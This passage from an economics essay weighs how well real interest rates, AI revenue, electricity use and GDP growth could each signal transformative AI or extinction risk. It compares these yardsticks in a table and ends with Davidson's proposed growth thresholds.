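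Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth. They used inflation-linked bonds, which show real rates directly, and surveys covering 89 countries. Share prices are a less useful guide, because fast growth could raise company profits but also raise interest rates, which would make those profits worth less today.

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Interest rates can't show which is true, so low rates are reassuring only to someone who already trusts investors' judgement about AI.

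Another difficulty is that the signal is small. A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over thirty years adds only about 0.35 percentage points to the 30-year rate, and yields on inflation-linked bonds can easily move that much for other reasons. Korinek and McKelvey also expect AI investment to push up interest rates by using more electricity, equipment and skilled labour, so rates could rise even if investors expected neither explosive growth nor disaster.

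Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept one version of this objection, taken from Trammell. If new goods keep extra spending valuable however rich people become, expecting growth gives them no reason to save less, and interest rates needn't rise. The benefits of AI could therefore fail to show up in interest rates as well as in GDP. The prospect of extinction would still raise rates, but the prospect of people gradually losing influence while staying alive and comfortable might not.

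### What GDP adds

The alternatives do better than world output on the cases it misses, though several depend on information that outsiders don't have.

| Yardstick | Could it register a danger early? | If measured growth is capped? | If the activity is outside GDP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Often, but nobody can measure it well | Yes | Yes |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Yes, though only insiders may know | Yes | Yes |
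| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Probably late | Yes | Not if the AI is never sold |
| Kokotajlo's five conditions | Yes, but only by judgement | Yes | Yes |
| Separate AI accounts | Perhaps, if they show research separately | Yes | Partly |
| AI revenue | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Electricity for AI | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Leading country's GDP | Earlier than world GDP, but often too late | No | No |
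| Real interest rates | Yes, if investors foresee it | For extinction, but perhaps not for growth | For extinction |

But most of these measures could rise sharply before AI changed what most people buy or how they work. A laboratory could automate its research, a data centre could double its power use, and investors could become alarmed. For growth to reach 20 or 30% and stay there, AI would have to change production on a scale that very few people could ignore. GDP is the only measure in the table that tests for such a change across a whole economy.

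Davidson keeps GDP as a measure of impact partly because it tends to rise and fall with military power, technology and how much civilisation can produce. Few things other than AI seem likely to speed up growth dramatically, so a large acceleration would be good evidence that AI was responsible. But GDP doesn't measure who receives the gains, and a boom in building data centres can raise it before anyone benefits from the AI. Household consumption and median income would be useful checks on both points.

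A lower threshold for GDP growth could also give a somewhat earlier signal. Davidson suggests measuring how long growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year, excluding recoveries from wars and disasters. The five-year average of world growth last exceeded 5% in 1974, so even the start of that range would be a clear break with the past half-century.
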